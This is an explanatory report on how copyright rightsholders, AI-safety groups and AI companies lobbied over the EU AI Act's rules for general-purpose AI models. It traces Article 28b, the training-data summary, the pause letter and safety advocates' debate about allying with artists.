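# How copyright interests and safety advocates shaped the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

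## The law and the groups that tried to shape it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. One chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, such as the model behind a chatbot, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The chapter imposes duties on copyright and the disclosure of training data on nearly all makers of these models. Makers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce severe risks, under rules referred to in this report as the frontier-risk provisions.

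The European Commission's April 2021 proposal contained neither set of duties. Both were added during the negotiations, while rightsholders, organisations worried about severe harm from advanced AI, and AI companies were lobbying over the text.

### From proposal to law

Most EU laws start as a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive, and pass only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt an identical text. Voters elect the Parliament directly, while the Council is made up of ministers from the member states. Each body works out the changes it wants to the proposal. In Parliament, one member, the rapporteur, leads the work on a given law, and other political groups can name "shadow" rapporteurs to follow it. In the Council, the country holding the six-month presidency is responsible for finding a common position.

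The treaties allow up to three rounds of this, called readings. In practice the two sides usually settle the text early, in closed meetings called trilogues between negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, counted 973 such meetings between 2019 and 2024, when 86% of proposals passed at first reading. The negotiators work from a table with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the emerging compromise. Staff handle much of the detail in technical meetings beforehand. Once there is a deal, the responsible committee in Parliament votes on it, and then the full Parliament and the Council must approve it. Members can still table amendments, but any that passed would reopen the talks with the Council, so few deals change much.

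Under this procedure, Parliament's negotiating mandate and the final law are public, but outsiders find it much harder to reconstruct the negotiations in between. The EU's General Court ruled in 2018 that the institutions may withhold the working tables of an ongoing trilogue only if they can justify doing so case by case, and it noted the lack of detailed and uniform minutes. Years later, as Del Monte recounts, the European Ombudsman still found the Council and the Commission too ready to refuse access to legislative documents.

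The Commission's 2021 proposal left out general-purpose models because it sorted AI systems by intended purpose. A program that ranks CVs, for example, counts as high-risk and faces strict requirements because its maker intends it for hiring. A large language model has no single intended purpose, so it fell into no category. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, traced this design to a Commission White Paper of February 2020, which had defined risk by sector and intended use. The Commission kept the design even though GPT-3, then one of the best language models, came out four months after the White Paper and ten months before the proposal.

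Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in late 2021, at first proposed making the gap explicit. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) suggested that selling or using a general-purpose system should trigger none of the Act's requirements. That would have left the duties with whoever turned the model into, say, a hiring tool, often a small company that could not see how the model was made. The Council settled its negotiating position in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT had made the question hard to avoid. Parliament had not yet settled its own, so the next round of lobbying concentrated there.

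### The copyright exception behind the dispute

EU copyright law already had a rule on automated copying, the text-and-data-mining exception in Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive. It lets anyone copy works to analyse them by computer, including for commercial purposes, and keep the copies for as long as they are needed for the analysis.

An AI company might copy a newspaper's free online articles with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves what it finds. Copying normally requires the owner's permission, but Article 4 removes that requirement on two conditions. The company must have lawful access to the articles, which it does if the pages are open to everybody, and the newspaper must not have reserved its rights. If the newspaper has made this reservation, or "opt-out", the company needs a licence. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. Under recital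 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), it can be made in metadata or in a website's terms and conditions. Many publishers use robots.txt, a small file that lists which crawlers should stay out.

The opt-out does not apply to Article 3, a separate exception for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act* (Quintais, 2025) describes how a Hamburg court applied the German version of that rule in September 2024 to LAION, a non-profit whose image datasets commercial developers have used. LAION's dataset contained links to images, not the images themselves. A company that follows those links to train a commercial model would therefore probably still need to rely on Article 4 or a contract, according to *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), an opinion by the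 European Copyright Society, a group of independent scholars. Some lawyers deny that training a generative model is text and data mining. The society thinks the exception applies to training, though perhaps not to every step.

Enforcement is the larger difficulty. Our newspaper may spot a crawler in its server logs if the crawler identifies itself, but it cannot inspect the training data. It therefore does not know whether the company obtained the same articles from another site that had copied them, or from an archive that predates the reservation. The European Copyright Society lists the timing and location of a valid opt-out among the points the law leaves unclear. The chatbot's answers are weak evidence because models rarely reproduce a training text word for word.

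The opt-out can work on a large scale when a dataset is public. Wolters Kluwer's 2023 blog post *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* describes a website that let artists search the data behind the image generator Stable Diffusion and ask for removal. The company running the site said that more than a billion artworks had been removed from the training set by late April 2023. Few developers of large language models offer anything similar.

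The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice shows how a lack of information about training data can weaken a publisher's claim. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google, alleging among other things that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. In November 2026 an Advocate General, whose opinions advise the judges without binding them, recommended that the Court decline to answer the questions about training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) states that nothing supported the assumption that the articles had been in the training data. It also states that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so better proof might not have saved the claim. Still, a publisher that cannot see the training data will struggle to prove that its articles were used. Disclosure thus became a demand in its own right, which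 people with quite different views of copyright could share.

### The camps and their bargaining power

The rightsholder groups include GESAC, which represents the societies that collect royalties for authors and composers; IFPI, which represents record companies; associations of book and press publishers; and unions of writers, actors and musicians. Broadly, they wanted AI companies to ask before using a work, pay for it and disclose what they had used. They could sue, and they could offer licences to large, well-kept archives, which developers want. It is uncertain how much leverage they gain from the threat of refusing a licence. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar's reasoning depends on publishers' ability to bargain with AI firms, which no competition authority has found them to have.

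Within the copyright camp, interests diverge over how to divide licensing money. By early 2025, the European Copyright Society reports, publishers, producers and collecting societies were sending authors and performers new contracts and competing for the right to license their work for training. A publisher that holds those rights gains from a strong opt-out, because developers must then negotiate with it. A novelist or session musician gains only if the contract passes on some of the money, and the society expects individual shares to be very small. It suggests considering a separate right to payment, or collective schemes, to ensure that creators receive something. Critics of the opt-out predict that dominant media companies will make artists sign away their training rights. Disclosure raised none of these problems, which probably helps explain why it was a convenient demand for the whole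 camp to share.

Safety organisations had no works to license and no market to withhold. The most visible in Brussels was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The Future Society, which works on AI governance, was also active. Academic researchers with similar concerns also took part. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) answered the Commission's public consultation on its April 2021 proposal in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*.

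These groups could offer expertise and ready-made legal text. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) included complete draft articles that would have required developers of general-purpose systems to assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks, register their systems in an EU database and submit to an outside assessment before sale. Its supporting arguments were fairly practical, covering biased or extremist output, leaked personal data, and the burden on small European firms that build on other companies' models. The paper does not mention copyright. By July 2023 the emphasis had moved, and Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, opened with leading AI researchers' warnings about the dangers of advanced systems. The institute also runs a reference website on the Act. A notice beside Uuk's *The AI Act* (2021) now puts its newsletter at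 over 40,000 subscribers, though it presumably had fewer during the negotiations.

Digital-rights groups, which campaign on surveillance, discrimination and privacy, often wanted the same provisions for different reasons. They brought legal knowledge and long-standing contacts in Parliament. In a statement from the Mozilla Foundation, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a US research group, called for the Act to treat general-purpose models as high-risk. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, agreed that the Act should cover them but warned against "being distracted by hype". He was concerned about chatbots in hospitals and banks. People who feared a catastrophe could ally with people who thought such talk a distraction, but the alliance needed careful wording.

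The open-culture groups Creative Commons, Communia and Open Future defend the public's freedom to use and share knowledge, and had fought rightsholders over copyright for years. On training data, they took a middle position. Communia considered the opt-out a fair balance and opposed replacing it, but also asked for a strong general duty of transparency so that creators could make an informed choice about opting out. The groups' support was useful to anyone who wanted disclosure without looking like a copyright lobby, but they would have withdrawn it if the duty had turned into a general licensing requirement.

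The large American developers, above all Google, Microsoft and Meta, had the most money and the most direct access, and they could delay or withhold products in Europe. They wanted the duties to fall on whoever uses a model for a risky purpose. *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, draws on documents the group obtained and describes years of direct pressure, tech-funded experts and a late intervention by the US government. The group says this lobbying got both Parliament and the Council to put off the question of general-purpose AI. The documents are good evidence of the lobbying, but the group is inferring that it caused the delay. The inference is plausible, though legislators also had the simpler problem that their draft had no place for such models.

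Europe had few developers of its own. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, was already building language models, and Mistral started in Paris only in 2023. They could not match the American budgets, but they could offer governments the prospect of a European industry and warn that regulation would kill it. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute had argued that the original creators of these systems were almost exclusively large American or Chinese companies, so duties on them would relieve European business. This was one of the safety camp's better arguments, and it weakened once there were European model makers who opposed the same duties.

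### Joint action, parallel pressure and trade-offs

Joint action means that groups sign the same text or coordinate their demands. It leaves evidence such as signatures, shared drafts and joint meetings with officials. *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022) is a small, clear example. It argues that leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act endangered both fundamental rights and safety. One author worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the other for the Future of Life Institute.

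Parallel pressure means that groups push on the same law at the same time without coordinating. Separate submissions with separate reasoning suggest it, though private contact is hard to rule out. The case of Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, is easy to misread. Rightsholders knew him well because he had been rapporteur for the 2019 Copyright Directive. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2022 that he had suggested a version of its definition of general-purpose AI in a draft opinion for the Legal Affairs Committee. Both camps could have dealt with Voss without speaking to each other, and the similarity of the definitions does not by itself prove that he took his from the institute.

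A trade-off occurs when one group's gain causes another group's loss. Negotiators may swap one provision for another, or they may use up time and goodwill on one issue that they needed for the other. Successive drafts in which a copyright clause grows stronger while a safety clause weakens don't prove a swap, because industry pressure on the safety clause alone would produce the same pattern. Proving a swap requires evidence that connects the two changes, such as a negotiating document that offers them as a package or matching accounts from people on opposing sides. A single participant's account is weaker evidence, because lobbyists like to claim victories and negotiators like to explain concessions.

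## How both concerns entered the Parliament's draft, early 2023

EU governments had begun work on rules for general-purpose AI well before ChatGPT. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* describes a 17 May 2022 meeting at which the member states discussed a French draft on the subject. The position the Council adopted on 6 December 2022 extended some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI that companies might build into a high-risk product.

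The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) proposed that an implementing act, a detailed follow-up rule, specify how those requirements would apply, rather than applying them directly. A consultation and an impact assessment would come first. Safety organisations thus had a principle they wanted, that the makers of general-purpose systems should have duties of their own, but almost no detail on what those duties would be. *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023) reported complaints that the Council's definition was fuzzy and that open-source projects would face heavy legal liability. The Council's announcement contained nothing on copyright.

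### The high-risk proposal

Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, led Parliament's work on the Act as rapporteurs. In February 2023 Tudorache still expected the law to include little about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). "I am more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator," he told Reuters.

Around the same time, he and Benifei proposed classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, as high-risk. The European Conservative dates the idea to February and says it was motivated by fear of disinformation campaigns. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* says only that the two had made the proposal by March.

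Axel Voss, who worked on the Act for the centre-right European People's Party, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". He had a point, because the Act judged risk by use, and asking ChatGPT to shorten an email is less risky than ranking job applicants. Supporters of the high-risk label could answer that only the developer can fix a fault in the underlying model, whichever use reveals it. A separate list of duties for developers would partly satisfy both sides.

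The rapporteurs presented such a list on 14 March. According to Meyer, citing the news site Euractiv, developers such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would have had to undergo external audits of a system's performance, predictability, interpretability and safety. They would also have had to document the risks they could not reduce and deal with bias in their training data. Meyer mentions no copyright duty.

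By 16 March these ideas were in Article 28b of the draft law. The Authors' Rights Initiative's *Authors and Performers Call for Safeguards Around Generative AI* (2023), a paper from a largely German coalition of guilds and unions, quotes the version of that date. That version contained a general requirement of safety and respect for fundamental rights, a duty to manage training data properly, and extra duties for systems whose text could pass for human writing. The coalition asked for copyright duties to be added, which suggests that the draft had none.

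Industry was lobbying hard. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 67 meetings on AI that members of Parliament reported for March 2023, more than in any other month that year up to October. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green involved in the negotiations, recalled that OpenAI asked for "flexibility" and that members of Microsoft's ethics team preferred voluntary commitments.

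In the following months Parliament dropped the high-risk label for general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this to the lobbying, which may well have helped. But Voss and other centre-right members had their own reasons to oppose the label, and the rapporteurs wanted a text that every group would support. The meeting counts cannot show how much of the change was due to lobbying.

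### The pause letter and Parliament's reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It warned of profound risks to society and said the laboratories were locked in an out-of-control race. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* now lists 31,810 signatories.

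Within a week the letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Another was Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, which had helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion (Kahn, 2023). The picture agency Getty Images was then suing over the use of its photographs to train that system. Artists who might have seen the signatories as allies therefore had one of their main opponents among them.

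Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported on 13 April that Parliament's negotiators rejected a moratorium. According to Table.Media, it was clear by then that the law would cover powerful models like those behind ChatGPT, and only the form of the rules was undecided.

That same day a different group of experts, from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere, published a policy brief on the question. Fifty-seven institutions and individuals supported them. Hendrix (2023), in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, linked the brief to the argument over who in the supply chain should be responsible. According to the Mozilla Foundation's summary, the experts wanted rules that applied from the development stage and stopped developers from escaping responsibility with a legal disclaimer. They also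 wanted companies to be accountable for the data they used. They preferred the Council's broad definition of general-purpose AI, because a narrower one would cover only the latest chatbots.

These experts and the Future of Life Institute therefore both pressed for duties on the original developers, though for different reasons. The brief relied on harms that models had already caused and did not call for a pause.

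On 17 April twelve members of Parliament answered the pause letter with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). The signatories were Tudorache, Benifei, eight shadow rapporteurs and two members who had drafted opinions for other committees. They included Voss and ranged from the Greens to the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists. They shared some of the institute's concerns, disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and accepted that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". They promised rules within the AI Act "specifically tailored to foundation models", the term Parliament then used for what the final law calls general-purpose AI models. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and President Joe Biden to convene a global summit.

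Max Tegmark, the institute's president, was "delighted". "They can think whatever they want as long as they do the right thing," he said of the charge of alarmism, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post. He said a key goal of the pause letter was to bring discussion of regulation into the mainstream.

By that standard the letter succeeded, since people from across the political spectrum who were drafting the law had answered it publicly. It is much harder to show that the letter changed the law. The rapporteurs had proposed external audits and risk documentation on 14 March, eight days before the date on the letter, and the main decision to cover these models had been reported before the twelve members replied. The letter may have made the duties harder to remove, or made the negotiators move faster.

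### A copyright proposal on the same day

On 17 April, Tudorache and Benifei also proposed making companies disclose the copyrighted material used to train generative AI, four sources who had been in the meetings told Reuters. The proposal won support across the parties. By Reuters' count, eleven days of drafting followed, ending in a political agreement on 27 April. Coulter and Mukherjee reconstructed the drafting in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* from interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to the discussions.

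Because the dates coincide, it could seem that the copyright and safety causes had joined forces. The same two rapporteurs were behind both moves, which concerned the same article. The accounts of four people who were in the room are also fairly good evidence for the date of the proposal, although none of them gave a name.

Nothing in the reporting connects the two moves beyond that. The twelve members did not mention copyright or authors in their letter. Coulter and Mukherjee quote nobody who says that safety advocates asked for disclosure, or that rightsholders supported the risk duties in return. They contrast the public letter about controlling advanced AI with the copyright proposal that members made privately on the same day.

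A simpler explanation for the timing is that the committee hoped to reach a common position by 26 April, so anyone with a late proposal had to make it that week. Disclosure had its own causes, including the Getty lawsuit and criticism of OpenAI for refusing to describe its training data. Both moves were responses to the public reaction to ChatGPT, and they came in the same week because of the committee's deadline.

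A weaker connection is still possible. Parliament's original task, regulating risky uses of AI, offered no obvious place for the copyright clause. Concern about powerful models had produced an article about the models themselves, and the rapporteurs could attach a rule on training data to it. In that sense the copyright camp benefited from the work of people worried about risk, whether or not the two groups ever spoke. But the article dates from mid-March at the latest, so the copyright camp benefited more from the earlier campaign for rules on general-purpose AI than from the pause letter.

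### What the authors and performers asked for

Two days later, on 19 April, the Authors' Rights Initiative sent its paper to Parliament, the Commission and the Council. The initiative's 43 guilds and unions represented writers, actors, musicians, photographers, translators and others. Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer, was one of the paper's three named authors. More than any other document from these months, the paper used safety concerns to argue for copyright.

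It began with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which listed twelve "specific risks", including false statements, disinformation, the proliferation of weapons, cybersecurity and "risky emergent behaviors". This was a shrewd choice, because legislators who might suspect the guilds of exaggerating a competitor's dangers were reading the manufacturer's own admissions. The guilds also said they shared the concern of AI experts about "a loss of control over such systems". The German screenwriters' guild cited the call for a moratorium as a sign that society needed more time.

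The argument that followed dealt mostly with invented news articles, false accusations against real people, fraud, and users who trust a chatbot too much. Weapons and emergent behaviour, the risks closest to the safety organisations' concerns, appeared in the quoted list but received no separate discussion.

Some of the expert work the guilds cited also fit their argument poorly. To support the claim that risks grow with the size of a model, they cited slides by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The slides contain a formula for how errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. If each token, a word or part of a word, has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1%, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct about 37% of the time. The formula does not include the size of the model, and a larger model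 with a lower *e* would be more likely to stay correct.

The legal argument was stronger. Article 28b already required respect for fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property, so the guilds asked Parliament to clarify that this clause covered copyright. A developer would have to show how it had collected its data and checked for opt-outs, that it had not obtained reserved works through a third party such as a research organisation, and that it had paid for protected works used without consent. This could have turned a general safety clause into a licensing rule without any change to the Copyright Directive.

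The guilds wanted these proofs before a model went on sale. Their other conditions for market entry included:

- full transparency about the training material, with an adequate share from European and from professional sources;
- liability for everything the system generated;
- no promotion of AI content over human work;
- a ban on the same company providing a foundation model and running a major search engine or social network;
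- a minimum share of computing in Europe.

The Future of Life Institute had also asked, in 2022, for an outside assessment before sale, so the two camps agreed that developers should have to prove something before entering the market, but disagreed about what. None of the guilds' conditions would have tested whether a model could resist human control or help somebody build a weapon. Several would have protected European culture and industry from competition, which is a legitimate aim but separate from safety.

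The copyright and safety groups' positions overlapped more closely on responsibility. The guilds argued that a small firm building on another company's model cannot fix the model's data or biases, while the developer can fix a fault once for everyone and refuse access to risky applications. The Future of Life Institute and the experts around AI Now made much the same case. All of these groups stood to lose if Parliament placed all the duties on a model's final user.

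The paper is still evidence of parallel pressure more than of joint action. Its signatories came from the creative professions, included no safety organisation, and took their material on risk from public sources. The paper also came too late to have caused the proposal of 17 April, but the coalition was able to quote a draft from 16 March, so it had evidently been following the talks and may have lobbied earlier. Safety advocates argued among themselves in online forums about whether to work with artists.

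### The options that failed

A political meeting on 19 April was supposed to confirm an agreement but turned into a technical discussion of general-purpose AI, and the committee vote planned for 26 April was postponed. Euractiv's *MEPs close in on rules for general purpose AI, foundation models* (2023) describes a revised text that circulated the day after the meeting. IAPP's *AI Act sets rules for 'foundational,' 'general purpose' AI models* (2023) explains that the text separated foundation models, which are trained on broad data and adaptable to many distinct tasks, from the wider class of general-purpose AI. Foundation models would face the stricter duties.

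Members of the Parliament considered at least one tougher rule on copyright. *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI* (Mukherjee, Foo and Coulter, 2023) cites a source who said that some committee members first proposed banning the use of copyrighted material for training altogether, but abandoned this in favour of disclosure. Coulter and Mukherjee report that Voss wanted to make companies ask rightsholders for permission before using their data, and that his colleagues rejected the idea as too restrictive for a young industry.

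These may be two accounts of the same proposal, since requiring permission means banning use without it. In either form, the rule would have reversed the opt-out system in the Copyright Directive, which Voss himself had steered through Parliament. Disclosure kept that system and was meant to give rightsholders better information for using it. The guilds had already written that transparency alone would not solve the problem of "illegitimate value extraction".

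The position of Voss, the copyright camp's best-known advocate, is also a reason not to treat the two causes as one coalition. He went further than the rapporteurs on copyright but not as far on risk. His signature on the letter of 17 April shows that he did not oppose all safety rules, but he did oppose the high-risk label, which would have imposed the heaviest duties on ChatGPT. Safety organisations that wanted that label for these models therefore could not count on his support.

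Between March and late April, the copyright provisions grew stronger and the high-risk label disappeared. This may have been a trade. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who took part in the talks, came close to describing one when she called the compromise "innovation-friendly" because it imposed transparency and quality requirements without the high-risk label. But Voss wanted both changes, as perhaps did others in his party. If these members had enough influence, both changes could have happened without anyone giving up one for the other.

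According to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European People's Party accepted a wider ban on biometric identification in these talks in exchange for the removal of a proposed ban on AI tools for the general monitoring of private communications. No comparable account links the copyright clause to the risk duties. Participants were evidently willing to tell journalists about bargains, so the lack of such a report is some evidence against a trade between the two, though it does not rule one out.

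### Article 28b

Parliament's two lead committees, for the internal market and for civil liberties, agreed on their text on 11 May. Its Article 28b placed one set of duties on every provider of a foundation model and added a second set for generative systems.

Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, goes through the provisions. Every provider had to show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks before and throughout development. The article named risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Providers also had to:

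- check their data sources for suitability and bias;
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- meet environmental standards;
- supply documentation and instructions to companies building on the model;
- register the model in an EU database.

These duties were broad, and unlike the final law, Parliament's text had no stricter tier for the most capable models. A mid-sized model that wrote advertising copy would have had the same risk duties as GPT-4. Parliament distinguished models mainly by what they produced, which suited a copyright rule better than a rule about extreme danger.

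The recitals, the explanatory passages that accompany the articles, softened the duties further. In the text the European Parliament adopted, recital 60g specifies that the duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". Recital 60h describes methods for third-party audits as still under development. It accepts internal assessment by developers and mentions independent evaluators as one way to test a model. According to Meyer, the rapporteurs' March proposal would have required external audits. Safety organisations thus secured a legal duty for developers to manage risk, but lost much of the outside checking that would have shown whether developers were fulfilling it.

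The word "corrigibility" in recital 60g may reflect safety advocates' influence. The recital lists it among the technical qualities required of a model, and AI safety researchers use it to mean that a system allows people to correct it or shut it down. The word also has an ordinary meaning, so it is weak evidence of who drafted the passage.

Providers of generative models also had to make clear that a machine had produced the content, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish "a sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law". The summary could be much less than a full list, although early news reports described a duty to disclose any copyrighted material.

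The open-culture group Creative Commons wanted developers to disclose less. Its *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* supported disclosure as a way to help rightsholders who wished to opt out, but suggested that a developer should only have to name a dataset such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A newspaper could then search the archive for its own articles, but it would not know whether the developer had filtered them out before training, and it could not search a private dataset.

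The wording was also hard to apply because copyright in Europe arises without registration. A developer would first have to work out which of billions of web pages were protected, and might reasonably say that it could not. Recital 60h left existing copyright law untouched, so rightsholders gained a source of information but no new right to refuse use of their work or to be paid for it.

Creative Commons was more worried about the safeguards against illegal output. It feared that regulators could read this clause as requiring copyright filters, which might also block lawful uses, and it objected to such a rule being "tacked on to the AI Act at the eleventh hour". Euractiv had reported that the clause on generative models was the only significant last-minute change to this part of the deal. The copyright provisions got into the text partly because they were added quickly, which also left little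 time to examine them.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. Industry's critics disagreed about the risk duties. Sarah Chander of the European Digital Rights network said the text covered foundation models only "to a limited extent" and was narrower than earlier drafts. The Future of Life Institute praised Parliament in July for assigning most responsibility to the builders of general-purpose systems.

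Trilogue negotiations opened on the evening of the vote. Parliament's draft put the risk duties and the copyright summary in the same article, and the large AI companies were soon campaigning against both.

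## The argument among safety advocates about working with artists

The same companies opposed the risk duties and the copyright summary, so safety organisations and rightsholders had a reason to work together. Some safety advocates had been arguing about such an alliance since late 2022, mostly on forums for AI safety researchers and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Few of these advocates were Brussels lobbyists, and they often had American law in mind, but they discussed at length whether strong copyright rules would make AI safer.

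### Barnett's case against an alliance

In December 2022, digital artists were protesting against AI images on ArtStation, a website where they show their work, and some were raising money for a lobbyist in Washington. A few safety advocates wanted to help because they thought anything that slowed AI would give researchers more time. Barnett (2022) argued against this in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and Barnett used the name for people who wanted to restrict AI to protect their livelihoods.

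Barnett argued that artists wanted to protect their incomes and did not share the concern about human extinction, so their rules would reduce that risk only by coincidence. He did not object to a safety advocate saying "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason", but he thought campaigning for the artists' own policies was unwise and possibly a little dishonest.

AI progress also depends on several inputs, chiefly computing power, data and better algorithms. If a law blocks one, work on the others continues, and the kind of AI that results depends on which one is blocked. Barnett therefore wanted rules designed to help safety research advance faster than dangerous capabilities. He feared that a poorly designed law would be hard to replace. In a later exchange he gave the example of a regulator staffed by people who cared only about jobs. He thought replacing them all would be harder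 than hiring people worried about extinction in the first place.

The most specific premise in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* was that if the US Congress let companies train commercial models only on permissively licensed or public-domain works, talking to a model might feel like talking to somebody from 95 years ago. The post also warned that researchers might lose data they needed for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Quintin Pope agreed in a comment, arguing that language models pick up human values mainly by imitating human writing, so a narrower range of writers could make the result less reliable and would be unfair to those left out.

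Barnett allowed one exception. If very powerful AI was less than five years away, there might be no time to get better laws, and helping friendly groups pass bad laws would be "desperate, but sensible". He expected it to take longer. His conclusion depended partly on that forecast, and someone who expected such AI sooner could accept all his other premises and still support the artists.

### What the commenters answered

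Several commenters disputed the premise about data. Lauro Langosco thought any strong restriction would most clearly slow AI capabilities, while its effects on alignment were speculative and probably smaller. For instance, developers fine-tune chatbots on users' conversations, which the artists' proposals were unlikely to affect. A commenter called Jsevillamol added that the most useful alignment data, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, was mostly not public. Enforceable copyright might even encourage companies to assemble better datasets, because they could then sell them.

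Another, scasper, said that the right test was whether a copyright rule would hinder alignment research more than it hindered risky research. Barnett had given no concrete example in which it would. c.trout pointed out that visual artists were asking for consent or payment, not a ban on scraping ordinary web text, so the example of the 95-year-old chatbot was far-fetched.

The premise about data was even weaker in Europe, because Parliament's draft required disclosure but did not restrict data. The worry about lock-in is more convincing, because Parliament's negotiators were reluctant to reopen the opt-out system.

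Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of alignment, offered a model of where a limit on data or computing should fall. In this model, a developer who has all the key algorithms but ignores safety needs *D* resources to build an AI that transforms society. Building it safely takes a larger amount, *A*. A developer who lacks some key ideas, as today's do, could still build an unsafe version by brute force with *M* resources. Kosoy guessed that *D* < *A* < *M*. A limit between *A* and *M* would then be ideal, because it would prevent the brute-force route but allow the safe one. A limit between *D* and *A* would be dangerous, because it would allow only the unsafe design. A limit below *D* would delay such an AI, but if a government later relaxed it gradually, the limit would pass through the dangerous range.

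Nobody knows these amounts, and a copyright rule would set its limit by who owned the text. Chris_Leong worried that such a rule would slow responsible projects in the West more than it slowed less responsible ones elsewhere.

David Manheim complained that the post discouraged cooperation without saying which kinds were harmful. Barnett answered that he would not, for example, fund the artists' lobbying group, the Concept Art Association, but was not asking anybody to refuse all contact. Manheim agreed about not funding the group. It raised over $270,000 through crowdfunding, according to *Progress in the fight against unethical AI* (Combrinck, 2025).

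### Ellen's case for funding lawsuits

Remmelt Ellen was the most persistent advocate of an alliance. He co-founded AI Safety Camp, which runs research programmes for newcomers to the field. In mid-2023 he sought money to help creators and others sue AI companies, using Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. In September he presented fellow effective altruists with a plan to help creators.

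Ellen's main argument was that courts could enforce existing law immediately, while new AI laws would take a year or two and might never pass. He also argued that companies could lobby to weaken a law about risk, as OpenAI had done over the "high-risk" label, but could only defend themselves against a lawsuit. His model was the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that had sued many coal plants over whatever violations it could find.

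Ellen also hoped that giving creators money without conditions would somewhat ease tensions between AI ethics and AI safety. Researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as discrimination and exploitation, resented the amount of money in AI safety and felt that its recipients ignored those harms. Many ethics researchers supported the artists but had little money to give them. A sympathetic reader doubted that a one-sided gesture would achieve much.

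Ellen considered the legal case stronger in Europe than in the United States. He said commercial text and data mining was illegal there, citing a provision that exceptions to copyright must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. He overlooked the text-and-data-mining exception in Article 4. A German appeal court has since rejected a claim against the dataset maker LAION, holding that the exceptions do apply to AI training. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* records that the court also required an opt-out to be "machine-actionable" and made the rightsholder prove it was valid. The claimant has appealed again, so the question is still open. The law in 2023 was much less settled than Ellen's plan assumed.

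Other safety advocates had different objections. Ellen wanted to extend the approach from copyright to employment, product-safety and environmental law, which one critic called poorly targeted. The critic argued that an AI that runs on nuclear power is no less dangerous than one that runs on coal, and that suing over past damage does little to protect against a system that becomes dangerous suddenly, perhaps before its release. Another noted that royalties could satisfy the artists without reducing the risk of extinction. Ellen replied that creators wanted to be asked for consent as well as paid.

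The critics also feared bad precedents, because a company that wins in court can cite the judgment afterwards. Ellen accepted this and said it was a reason to prepare a European case slowly. He added that judges in Europe's civil-law countries are not formally bound by earlier rulings, though they look at them.

Advocates disagreed more sharply about goodwill. Some feared that nuisance lawsuits would alienate sympathetic employees at the AI labs. On Manifund, the commenter J C asked how suing people could cause less conflict than talking to them, and argued that good relations had brought safety advocates trust and even some direct decision-making power. Ellen thought that a decade of playing "good cop" had mostly helped the labs grow.

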